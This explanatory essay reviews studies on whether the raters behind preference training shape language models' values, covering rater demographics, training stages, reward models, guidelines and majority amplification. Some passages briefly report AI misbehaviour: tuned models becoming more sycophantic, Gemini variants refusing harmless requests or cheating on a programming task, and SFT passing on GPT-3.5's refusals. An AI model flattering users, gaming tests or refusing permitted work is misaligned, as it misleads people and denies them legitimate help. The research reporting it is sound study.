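To show that raters caused a difference between two models, researchers need to change only the raters and keep the prompts, answers, starting model and training method the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to this design in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They trained language models separately on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The resulting models differed by a few points out of 100, and some of the study's technical choices made a larger difference.

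### The same answers, different judges

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to score answers to questions about gender. The questions came from existing tests of harm and bias, and one asked why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a model without safety filtering, wrote the answers. The researchers instructed it to write some of them as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or a supporter of equality, so the answers expressed a wide range of values.

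Each participant scored five of the 1,761 answers on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness (how well the answer identifies and considers the user's emotions). About three people scored each answer, and they all gave the same score on a given quality only about 15% of the time.

Some groups gave different scores on average. Ali and colleagues write that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds (an odds ratio of 0.82), not points on the scale. If 30% of women called an answer toxic, about 26% of men would. The odds of giving a higher score for emotional awareness were 1.27 times as high for conservatives as for liberals, and 1.44 times as high for Black participants as for White participants.

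Helpfulness scores did not differ significantly by gender, politics or ethnicity, even though many of the answers took sides on gender roles. The 94 participants aged 51 to 60 found answers less helpful than the youngest group did. Participants over 60 did not, so the result may be peculiar to those 94 people.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each group's ratings. Both groups in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' answers for toxicity (from 0 to 1) and emotional awareness (1 if present, 0 if absent). The table shows the average differences across the seven models.

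| Comparison | How the groups rated the answers | How the trained models differed |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women saw more toxicity | The women's model scored 0.035 lower on toxicity |
| Liberals and conservatives | Liberals saw less emotional awareness | The liberals' model scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness |
| White and Black participants | White participants saw less emotional awareness | The White participants' model scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness |

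All three differences are statistically significant. Emotional awareness is scored as either present or absent, so the difference of 0.049 means that about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware.

### Why stricter raters produced better-scoring models

In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women were stricter about toxicity, and liberals and White participants were stricter about emotional awareness. Conservatives and Black participants rated the answers higher for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings showed less of it.

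Ali and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but the training method may be the reason. DPO learns from comparisons between answers, so a group's generous scoring matters only if it removes distinctions between them. Suppose a strict group gives a kind answer 4 points, a bland one 2 and a dismissive one 1, while a generous group gives them 4, 4 and 2. Both groups teach the model to avoid dismissive answers, but only the strict group teaches it to prefer kind answers to bland ones.

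The study's tests for side effects fit this explanation. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.083 and reduced toxicity by about 0.146. If the generous groups' ratings had trained the models less in every respect, those models should also have been noticeably more toxic. But toxicity did not differ detectably between models trained on liberals' and conservatives' emotional-awareness ratings, or between those trained on White and Black participants' ratings. The groups apparently all trained the models to avoid hostile answers and differed over something narrower.

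The corresponding test for gender is less informative. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ in emotional awareness from models trained on men's. But training on everyone's toxicity ratings cut toxicity by 0.242 and raised emotional awareness by only 0.068. At that ratio, the gender gap of 0.035 in toxicity would produce a gap of only about 0.01 in emotional awareness, which the study was probably too small to detect. Ali and colleagues conclude that a group's preferences don't cause unintended changes in unrelated behaviour. Their results show this only for differences between groups, since training on ratings of either toxicity or emotional awareness changed both.

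Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini's standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberals and White participants. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might then seem more emotionally aware to Black users but score lower with GPT-4o-mini. Asking members of each group to rate the finished models could separate the two explanations, but the study relied on the AI scorer. Without those ratings, the scores can't show that one group's feedback made a model better at recognising emotions.

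### Raters and training choices compared

The same study varied the rating scale, the method of combining ratings and the training algorithm. The table compares their effects on toxicity with the effect of the raters' gender.

| Change | Further reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| Five-point scale instead of a yes/no scale | 0.044 |
| All individual ratings instead of each answer's average | 0.013 |
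| All individual ratings instead of the majority's rating | 0.084 |
| All individual ratings instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, another training algorithm | 0.139 |

Switching between women's and men's ratings mattered about as much as changing the rating scale, and less than half as much as switching between all ratings and the majority vote. Compared with the untrained model, toxicity fell by 0.242 with all ratings, 0.158 with the majority vote and 0.039 with only unanimous ratings.

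Part of the last difference comes from the amount of data. Raters were unanimous about only about 260 of the 1,761 answers, so a model trained on those had little to learn from. The amount of data explains the majority-vote result less well, because averaging also leaves one score per answer, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229. With about three raters and five possible scores, there was often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Majority vote therefore worked only slightly better than keeping one random rating per answer (0.146). Ali and colleagues argue that the discarded ratings contained minority perspectives. Those ratings may also have helped because an average of three scores is more reliable than a single score.

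GRPO generates several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. Its poor result may come from the researchers' settings rather than the algorithm, so this comparison is the least certain in the table.

For emotional awareness, the choice of raters made a larger relative difference. The liberals' and conservatives' models differed by 0.049, more than half of the 0.083 that training on everyone's ratings added. This comparison is rough because the group models had less training data, but it suggests that how much the choice of raters matters depends on which quality they judge, even when the answers are the same.

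Developers are also unlikely to replace a pool of only men with a pool of only women. If the effect is proportional to each group's share, raising women's share of a pool from 30% to 50% would lower the toxicity score by about 0.007, and raising conservatives' share from 20% to 50% would lower emotional awareness by about 0.015. Few users would notice average changes this small. The average could still hide large changes in a few answers. A drop of 0.035 could mean that every answer became slightly milder or that a few hostile answers in a hundred disappeared.

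### Did only the raters change?

The two models in the ethnicity comparison differed in more than their raters' ethnicity. Each participant scored five answers from the same set of 1,761, but no group scored the whole set. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 scores for each quality, so they scored fewer than half of the answers. The two models therefore learned partly from different answers. Most Black participants probably lived in the United States, whereas the White participants lived in both the United States and Germany, and Ali and colleagues don't report matching the training groups by country. Some of the gap between the models might come from differences between American and German raters, or between the English answers and their German translations.

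Agreement among seven models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all seven learned from the same people. If the 138 Black participants had unusual tastes, every model would reflect them. A useful control would be to divide the women at random into two halves, train a model on each half and measure the difference between the two models. Without it, we can't tell how much of a gap of 0.035 or 0.049 could arise between any two sets of raters.

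Members of each group also disagreed with one another. Agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the other groups. A model trained on women's ratings therefore learned a modest average tendency in women's scores rather than a standard that most women share.

The way answers were paired may have added noise. DPO normally requires both answers in a pair to respond to the same prompt. If they did here, most pairs must have combined scores from two people, because each participant saw so few answers. An answer could then be marked as better because its rater was more lenient, which can't happen when one person compares both.

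Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 answers, and the scores matched their judgments about 85% of the time. Random mistakes at this rate would make real differences look smaller. If 15% of the emotional-awareness scores were wrong, with errors equally likely in both directions, a measured gap of 0.049 would mean a true gap of 0.07. Systematic mistakes could create a false gap, for example if GPT-4o-mini scored answers higher for sympathetic phrases that only one group had rewarded.

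The researchers also chose their comparisons after analysing the ratings. For example, they trained models on men's and women's toxicity scores because those scores differed. They left out liberals' and conservatives' toxicity scores, which did not differ significantly and would probably have produced similar models. This is a sensible way to test whether a known difference in ratings carries over to the trained models, but it can't show how often swapping groups changes a model. All the prompts also concerned gender, a topic on which women and men may disagree more than usual, so the effect on ordinary requests could be smaller.

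The choice of raters made little difference to accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model answered 1,000 questions. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy after training on opposing groups' ratings differed by less than one percentage point in each comparison. The participants hadn't rated knowledge, so this result is expected if group differences affect only the qualities that groups judge differently.

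Some of the paper's figures conflict, but the conflicts don't change its main results. The abstract gives the gap between conservatives and liberals in emotional awareness as 27.9%, but the detailed results show that 27.9% is the gap in sensitivity and that the gap in emotional awareness is about 27%. Ali and colleagues repeat the mistake in the version published in the proceedings of AAAI-26, an AI conference. The paper also gives the number of answers as both 1,761 and 1,762. The p-values for the five-point scale's advantages over the three-point and yes/no scales are almost identical (0.0140 and 0.0141), although one advantage is more than twice as large as the other, so one p-value may be wrong.

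### When raters share a stronger preference

The small effects in Ali and colleagues' study could mean that DPO passes on raters' preferences only weakly, or that the groups' preferences were similar. Experiments with stronger preferences favour the second explanation. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports tests on a dataset with biases deliberately added to the annotators' choices, and on MultiPref, where real raters had preferences about length and formatting. Every model trained with DPO learned the shared bias in every setting tested, including models with half a billion and 8 billion parameters. A method designed to correct the bias removed most of it. These tests show that a model can learn a preference shared by a whole rater pool, but they don't show that demographic groups differ enough for swapping them to matter.

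Training can pass on political preferences in the same way. *PoliTune* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO on right-leaning preference data, and the models moved to the right on the Political Compass quiz. The study changed the content of the data rather than the people judging it, so its result shows what might happen if every rater always chose the right-leaning answer and every prompt offered one. Real rater pools are more divided, and many of the prompts they see have nothing to do with politics.

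Reddit communities are real groups whose preferences may differ more than those of men and women in general. *ComPO* (2024) presents a training method that tells the model which community a preference came from. Compared with ordinary DPO, it did particularly well in communities about politics and gender, especially r/Conservative. But communities also differ in the topics they discuss, which can't be separated from their preferences. The researchers struggled to recruit enough community members and used other people as judges. At least one judge flagged 14.2% of the new method's answers and 18.8% of ordinary DPO's as gibberish or repetitive, which makes these models poor stand-ins for a commercial assistant.

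### Tailoring a model to each rater

Another approach is to measure how much people lose when a model learns from everybody instead of from them individually. If raters wanted very different things, a model trained on a mixed pool would disappoint many of them, and a model tailored to each person would do much better. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM-X* by inviting PRISM's participants back about two years later. The 530 who returned came from 52 countries. They held conversations on four kinds of subject, each with four anonymous models side by side.

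All the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, except for some of the prompted models, which had 70 billion parameters. The pooled model had further training with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings. The individually tuned model learned from the same ratings and also learned a short numerical code for each person. The prompted models received a written description of the participant instead of further training.

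| Model | Favourite after the first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 31.8% | +5.78 points |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 points |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 points |

With four models, each would get 25% of the first choices by chance. Participants rated the conversations from 0 to 100, and the individually tuned model scored 1.46 points higher than the pooled one. This gap was statistically significant, but the gap in first choices was only borderline significant. Participants said they would hypothetically pay 10 cents more for a weekly subscription to the individually tuned model than to the pooled one.

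Describing people by their demographics worked worst. The prompted model averaged 52 points when given only facts such as the participant's age, gender and employment, and 59 when given a summary of the person's earlier conversations and preferences. The individually tuned model averaged 65, and its numerical codes may have captured tastes that demographic categories miss. But the prompted models wrote shorter answers, which explains much of why they were less popular.

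The advantage of the tuned models over the generic one did not vary significantly between conversations about controversies, values, emotional wellbeing and any topic the participant chose, although tailoring might be expected to help most where people disagree. People from dozens of countries evidently wanted similar enough things that one model could serve most of them nearly as well as a tailored one, even on controversial subjects.

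Kirk and colleagues offer another explanation, which leaves more room for group differences. People who raise a subject may have similar views about how a model should discuss it. If religious participants ask most of the questions about prayer, a pooled model can learn to answer such questions as religious people prefer, which partly tailors it to them without its knowing who is asking. A pool with few religious members would lose this benefit because it would supply few questions about prayer and few religious judgments.

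Kirk and colleagues did not train a model on a narrow pool, so their experiment can't show what such a pool would do. Testing that would have required a fifth model, trained on the same amount of feedback but only from, for example, young American graduates. The 1.46-point gap indicates how much individual tailoring added to training on a diverse pool, with this method and little data per person. The harm from a skewed pool could be larger or smaller. The pooled model's lead over the generic one also doesn't show that diversity helped, because any extra training on the kinds of conversation these participants had might have produced a similar gain.

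### A diverse pool's shared tastes

PRISM-X also found that a diverse pool doesn't avoid the faults that raters commonly reward. The two tuned models' opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose an answer. At that rate, 49 extra characters would raise the odds by about 25%, which is most of the pooled model's 31% advantage over the generic model. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the pooled model's lead shrank sharply, while the individually tuned model kept a significant one.

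The tuned models were also more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. GPT-5.4 scored them 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale than the models without this training. They also behaved more like a friend and less like a tool (+0.63) and gave more specific answers (+0.46). Participants gave higher ratings for all three tendencies, even after the researchers controlled for length. Each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, so the 0.50 increase would correspond to about 1.1 points, not far below the 1.46 that individual tailoring added.

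Replacing the human judges with GPT-4o had little effect on the models' overall ranking. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and conversation transcripts, then asked it to rank the four models as that participant would. Its rankings produced nearly the same average scores as the humans' rankings, although it put the pooled model slightly ahead of the individually tuned one. But it identified a participant's actual favourite only 40.1% of the time, while people's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in 68.8% of cases. Averages over many people can stay much the same even when the individual judgments behind them change. With only four models to rank, though, a close match in the averages is not very hard to achieve.

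### Narrow panels choosing a model

The original PRISM study did include narrow groups of raters, in the simulated panels that each chose one existing model for everybody. It reported that panels of American men chose worse for the population than representative panels did, by a demanding standard called first-order stochastic dominance. The study drew each kind of panel many times and compared the full range of outcomes. For any level of satisfaction, the narrow panels were at least as likely as the representative ones to choose a model that fell below it, so the result doesn't depend on which level counts as good enough.

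The simulation doesn't completely isolate the raters' tastes, because PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts. A panel of men differs from a representative panel in what its members asked as well as in how they judged the answers. Subject matter strongly affected the rankings. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did very well in conversations about controversial topics but not when participants chose the subject, while Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A group that raised more controversial topics could therefore choose a different model even if its members judged every answer the same way other people would.

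## Which training stage sets a model's values?

When preference optimisation begins, a model already has tendencies from pretraining and from the example answers used in SFT. If those earlier stages determine how it answers contested questions, a different rater pool can change little. Ali and colleagues compared models that shared a starting point, so their experiments couldn't show how much the starting point matters. Other researchers have measured a model's stances after each stage of training, or trained different starting models on the same preference data.

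### From pretraining to SFT

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 550 questions drawn from PRISM's prompts, 50 on each of 11 contested topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. Each model answered every question five times at regular points in training. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic, and two of the researchers agreed with 92% of a sample of 100 classifications. The researchers averaged the results across each topic's questions and treated the resulting shares of supporting, neutral and opposing answers as the model's values on that topic.

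The study started with four purely pretrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. Each model then went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains tasks and answers that another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated from 175 examples written by people.

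SFT on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's neutral share on immigration by 38 percentage points, and the share was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. SFT on Alpaca raised the same model's neutral share by just one point and its supporting share by 15. These shifts matched the training data, in which 72.3% of the WildChat conversations on the tested topics were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples took the supporting side. Of 500 neutral WildChat conversations that the researchers examined more closely, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. The model therefore probably became more neutral largely by imitating GPT-3.5's reluctance to answer.

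Part of any change during SFT may come from the model learning to answer questions at all, since a pretrained model often doesn't. Comparing the two datasets avoids this problem. Both versions of the Llama model started from the same pretrained weights and learned to answer, yet their neutral shares on immigration ended about 37 points apart. The choice of example answers caused that difference, even though neither dataset was meant to teach a political stance.

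Nobody compared answers during this step, but OpenAI's raters may still have influenced it through the example answers, which OpenAI's models generated. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 on human feedback, and presumably the GPT-3.5 models behind WildChat too.

Google's much larger commercial models show a similar pattern on safety. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, applied SFT but no later training to the purely pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the finished products on tests of how often they refused harmless requests that looked dangerous, complied with harmful ones, and cheated on a programming task. If the later stages hardly changed Gemini's refusals, the raters who supplied preferences for those stages can't have changed them much either.

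The team warns against extending this finding to other model families, and it did not test political stances. It is also unclear how much human judgment went into the SFT examples. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google states that its post-training data include both example answers and human preference data, but Google received no credit there for explaining how it acquires them. Even Google's researchers find it hard to trace a behaviour back to particular examples. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing examples of an unwanted behaviour from the SFT data often works poorly.

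### Preference data with little contrast

After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues trained their models on two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO needs a separate reward model, and SimPO is a relative of DPO that doesn't compare the new model with the old one. They conclude that preference optimisation caused "minimal to no" drift in values.

The paper's own figures for UltraFeedback are less clear-cut. PPO raised the share of answers supporting action on climate change by 20 points and the share supporting immigration by 11. SimPO raised them by 27 and 18 points. DPO barely changed the supporting share on either topic, but raised the opposing share by 10 points on both. SimPO's 27-point change means that more than one answer in four took a different stance, which users could notice, and it isn't far below the 38 points from SFT on WildChat.

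However, these shifts provide little evidence about human raters, because an AI model produced the labels in UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF contains the choices of Anthropic's hired raters, and training on it left the smaller Llama model's stance on abortion largely unchanged with all three algorithms. The researchers report the same pattern for other topics.

To find out why, Bhatia and colleagues compared the stances of the chosen and rejected answers. In most pairs from both datasets, the two answers expressed nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. If both answers to a question about immigration are neutral, a progressive and a conservative might still choose differently, but their choices would teach the model about style. These datasets mostly fail the second of the four conditions for a rater pool to matter, which is that the training prompts and answers bring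 out the groups' differences.

### The same answers with the labels swapped

Bhatia and colleagues then built a dataset whose paired answers contrasted much more. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF on the 11 topics and had a large Qwen model write two answers to each, one arguing for a value and one against it. The supporting answer was always labeled as preferred in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answer in the other. Switching versions resembles replacing raters who all support the value with raters who all oppose it, while keeping every prompt and answer the same.

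The table shows how far the smaller Llama model moved towards the winning side, starting from the version with SFT on WildChat.

| Topic | Algorithm | Change in supporting share when support won (points) | Change in opposing share when opposition won (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | DPO | +84 | +90 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +43 | 0 |
| Abortion | PPO | −1 | +1 |
| Immigration | DPO | +53 | +46 |
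| Immigration | SimPO | +15 | +2 |
| Immigration | PPO | 0 | +8 |
| Climate action | DPO | +44 | +57 |
| Climate action | SimPO | +24 | +2 |
| Climate action | PPO | +5 | +4 |

DPO turned a model that was almost always neutral on abortion into one that nearly always took whichever side the labels favoured. Preference optimisation can therefore override what a model learned in SFT if the preference data favour different behaviour.

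Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between the algorithms to their design. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and SimPO stops changing the model once the preferred answer is likelier than the rejected one by a set margin. But they also trained DPO with a learning rate 20 times that of the other two. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model, so some of DPO's advantage may come from that.

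The results for PPO also depended on the starting model. When training favored opposing responses, PPO raised their share by 37 points on immigration and 42 on climate action in the model that had SFT on Alpaca. These figures conflict with the paper's general claim that PPO preserves values. But the paper prints identical changes for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

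The weak effect of HH-RLHF is therefore little evidence about whether the choice of raters matters. Anthropic's raters seldom had a choice between opposing stances, and a different pool would seldom have had one either. Raters' views would be much more likely to influence the model if a developer collected preferences on more contested prompts, with answers that took different sides. Community Alignment is closer to this, since its four answers to each prompt were meant to express diverse values.

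The synthetic test has the opposite weakness. Like *PoliTune*'s right-leaning data, it represents raters who all agree and always choose between two clear sides. The effect of a modest majority is harder to predict. Bhatia and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for DPO, at which a 60-to-40 majority would in theory make an undecided model take the majority's side about 98% of the time. But they report that lowering β made DPO move their models less, the opposite of what the theory predicts, so actual training may stop far short of 98%.

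### What a reward model inherits

A developer usually builds a reward model from an existing language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that gives a score. The language model's tendencies can then affect training both through the model being trained and through the scores that are supposed to represent the raters.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" in 54 variations, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They had each model score one-word answers from a dictionary that psychologists use to study values. The dictionary includes words for agency, the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and for communion,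 relationships with other people (love, family, friendship).

When the reward models ranked words as the greatest thing, Llama-based models placed words of agency higher than Gemma-based models did, and words of communion lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, which means the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random Llama-based model would rank a word of agency higher than a random Gemma-based one would about 61% of the time. The two families also had much in common, as both had more words of communion than of agency among their ten highest-scoring words. Gemma averaged five of communion and none of agency, and Llama averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

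One developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" while the Gemma-based model gave its highest to variations of "Love". Differences in developers' preference data therefore don't explain the gap. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast, between agency and communion, in the underlying chat models and in the versions that had only been pretrained. So the contrast existed before Meta's or Google's raters had judged any answers, although later training by the two companies may have added to it.

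### How much preference data narrows the gap

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from small instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through and had not closed by the end.

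Larger datasets reduced the gap further. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the researchers needed roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. This suggests that enough human judgments can overcome some inherited preferences. Commercial developers can collect more than 100,000 pairs. OpenAI's rankings for InstructGPT would have produced at least 198,000 (33,000 prompts with six or more pairs each), although pairs from the same ranking contain overlapping information.

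Other gaps lasted longer. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from both of the others after training on 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly from each other after training on more than 630,000 pairs. The team had used a method designed to preserve the starting model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its preferences too.

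The experiments roughly compare the effects of the starting model and the preference data. Changing the preference dataset made little difference to the gap, while the choice between Llama and Gemma mattered throughout training. But Christian and colleagues did not choose the two datasets for differences in their raters' values, and neither was built around agency and communion. Raters who clearly preferred one kind of answer, and had many chances to choose it, might have moved the scores much faster.

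It is also uncertain how much the inherited difference would matter to users. The researchers argue that it would affect chat models trained with these reward models, but they did not train any such chat models. A preference for "freedom" over "love" in a one-word answer may not change advice about a job offer or a divorce. Earlier work found similar patterns in high-scoring answers of several words, which is some evidence that the preference extends beyond single words.

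### A left lean without partisan raters

A reward model can also acquire a political slant when nobody has expressed a political preference. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used several reward models to score 13,855 pairs of statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

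Left-leaning raters could have caused that result, so Fulay and colleagues trained reward models that had never learned from their preferences. They trained three sizes of an open model called Pythia separately on each of four datasets of true and false statements, teaching the reward models to score true statements above false ones. The datasets covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, questions that tend to draw false answers from language models, and simple facts written by AI models. The researchers searched the datasets for political content, found it in at most about 2% of the examples, and removed it. The reward models still leaned left in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left.

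The models' political lean varied by topic. The models trained on truthfulness data favoured left-leaning statements most strongly on labour unions, but scored right-leaning statements higher on taxes and the death penalty. The public reward models also leaned right on taxes.

Fulay and colleagues could not identify the cause of the left lean. To check whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared words such as "no" and "not", they trained a much simpler model that recognised only words and phrases of up to three words. It showed a similar lean with the AI-written facts, but no clear pattern with the other three datasets. The starting model may be responsible, since pretraining could have linked some political positions with the kind of writing that states facts. The test may also have contributed, because GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning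 ones sound more factual.

Researchers could narrow down the cause of the left lean by swapping the labels, so that reward models learn to prefer false statements. If learning to prefer truth causes the lean, these models should lean right. If they still lean left, the starting model or the test statements would be the more likely cause.

Whatever the cause, Fulay and colleagues' finding weakens the case for inferring left-leaning raters from a model's left lean, such as the one Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's tuned models. A company could ask raters only which answer is accurate and still get a slanted reward model, and a politically balanced pool would not correct it. The study doesn't show how large a slant a finished assistant would acquire this way, because it tested only reward models, whose scores have no common scale, and trained no chat model with them.

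### Instructions and screening

The developer also decides what question the raters answer. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an account by a contract worker for GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google's Gemini. She was shown a prompt and two answers, and her task was to choose the one that best fitted the guidelines, regardless of her own opinion, and rate it on any violations.

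If raters follow such guidelines, the makeup of the rater pool matters less. In the earlier invented example, groups A and B were 40 points apart on a contested question. Suppose a guideline now settles nine comparisons in ten and leaves the tenth to the rater. The guideline's author then has far more influence than either group. The gap between the groups shrinks to 4 points, and changing the pool from 90% A and 10% B to an even split moves the pooled rate by 1.6 points instead of 16.

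Guidelines rarely remove all differences between groups of raters. The same worker reported that raters received as little information as possible and that the rules changed too quickly for anyone to enforce them consistently. Raters who don't know the current rule have to use their own judgment, so those differences can return. The wording of the task can also change which groups differ, as Lerner and colleagues found when they asked people to guess the average American's view instead of giving their own.

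Some instructions to annotators are openly political. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, citing internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees, reports that xAI told the annotators who train its chatbot to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The sample prompts included the question of whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Annotators can favor one political side when they rate answers to such prompts, unlike with most of the pairs in HH-RLHF, but xAI told them which kind of answer to be suspicious of. A progressive annotator who followed these instructions would mark down answers that she might otherwise have preferred.

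xAI's policy may have overridden its annotators' opinions without overriding everything else, since Grok still leaned left overall in Schaul's 2026 test. Besides the training data that Grok may share with other chatbots, a reward model's inherited preferences could have worked against the instructions. The excerpts from xAI's documents don't show how much of Grok's training used them.

Instructions can also change who judges a particular prompt. Google's contractor once told Gemini raters to skip prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics. Android Authority reports that the contractor later told them not to skip such prompts. The whole pool then judged specialised answers, rather than mostly people who knew the subject, although the company hadn't hired or dismissed anyone. Such a rule would also matter for opinions if raters could skip subjects that upset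 or bored them, because the raters who judged those subjects might not share the views of those who skipped them.

Screening changes the rater pool before any rating begins. OpenAI selected InstructGPT's raters partly for agreeing with its researchers, including on which texts were sensitive. Suppose half of the applicants in every country share the researchers' view of what counts as offensive and half don't. If 80% of those who agree pass the screening test and 40% of those who disagree do, two thirds of the pool will share the researchers' view. Recruiting in more countries would not restore the balance, because applicants who disagree would still fail more often in each country.

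## Does combining ratings matter more than who gave them?

Even if a developer recruited raters who matched the public perfectly and followed only their own judgment, the finished model's answers could still fail to reflect the views of a large minority. This is because training combines the raters' judgments into one reward for each answer and then pushes the model towards the answer with the higher reward. If that is the main problem, developers should change how they combine ratings rather than whom they recruit.

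### How 60% becomes 98%

If a contested question has two possible answers, A and B, and 60% of a representative pool of raters prefer A, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, its odds of giving A after training are the raters' odds, 1.5, raised to the power 1/β.

At a β of 1, the odds stay at 1.5 to 1 and the model gives A 60% of the time. At a β of 0.1, the odds rise to about 58 to 1 and the model gives A 98.3% of the time. People who prefer B would almost never see their answer, even though the pool included them in the right proportion.

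Now suppose only 40% of the public prefers A, but 60% of a skewed rater pool does. At a β of 0.1, a model trained on a representative pool's ratings would give A 1.7% of the time, while one trained on the skewed pool's ratings would give it 98.3% of the time. The pool's composition determines which answer the model favors, but how often the model still gives the other answer depends on how the ratings are combined.

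| Share of the pool that prefers A | Model gives A at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 30.8% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | over 99.99% |

At a β of 0.1, a skew that raises A's share from 60% to 80% barely changes the model, while one that raises it from 40% to 60% reverses the model's stance. At a β of 1, either skew moves the model by 20 points. A method that preserves disagreement therefore also limits the damage an unrepresentative pool can do. These figures describe the theoretical optimum, and Bhatia and colleagues' experiments suggest that real training may not get close to it.

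Some real disputes are close enough that the makeup of the rater pool could decide them. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported keeping ethnic-based privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% preferred equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians wanted equal treatment. If people rated answers as they answered the survey, a model that started evenly split would stay close to even after training on a national pool at a β of 0.1. An all-Malay pool would push it above 99% in favor of the privileges, and an all-East-Malaysian pool would push it above 99% in favor of equal treatment.

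A setting that amplifies the majority suppresses minority views on contested questions, but it can improve accuracy on factual ones. If 60% of raters recognise the correct answer, a model that gives it 98.3% of the time is better than one that reproduces the raters' mistakes.

### Reproducing the raters' split

The penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't reliably protect minority preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that without the penalty, even a 51-to-49 split among raters leads to a model that always gives the majority's answer. With the penalty, the model reproduces the split only if the penalty's weight, β, is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to give either answer.

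They call the extreme case preference collapse. If the starting model never gives an answer, training can't introduce it, however many raters like it. A very unlikely answer can become common only if β is small enough or its support among raters is strong enough. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A but the model starts with a 1% chance of giving it. Even at a β of 0.1, training raises that chance to only 37%, so the majority's preferred answer is underrepresented.

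Xiao and colleagues looked for such imbalances in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities. The starting models usually gave one answer a much higher probability than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that length partly explains the imbalances, because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and so falls quickly as the text gets longer. These imbalances don't show how often a whole viewpoint disappears, because a model can express the same opinion in many ways. A long defence of B may be much less likely than a short defence of A even if the model takes B's side half the time.

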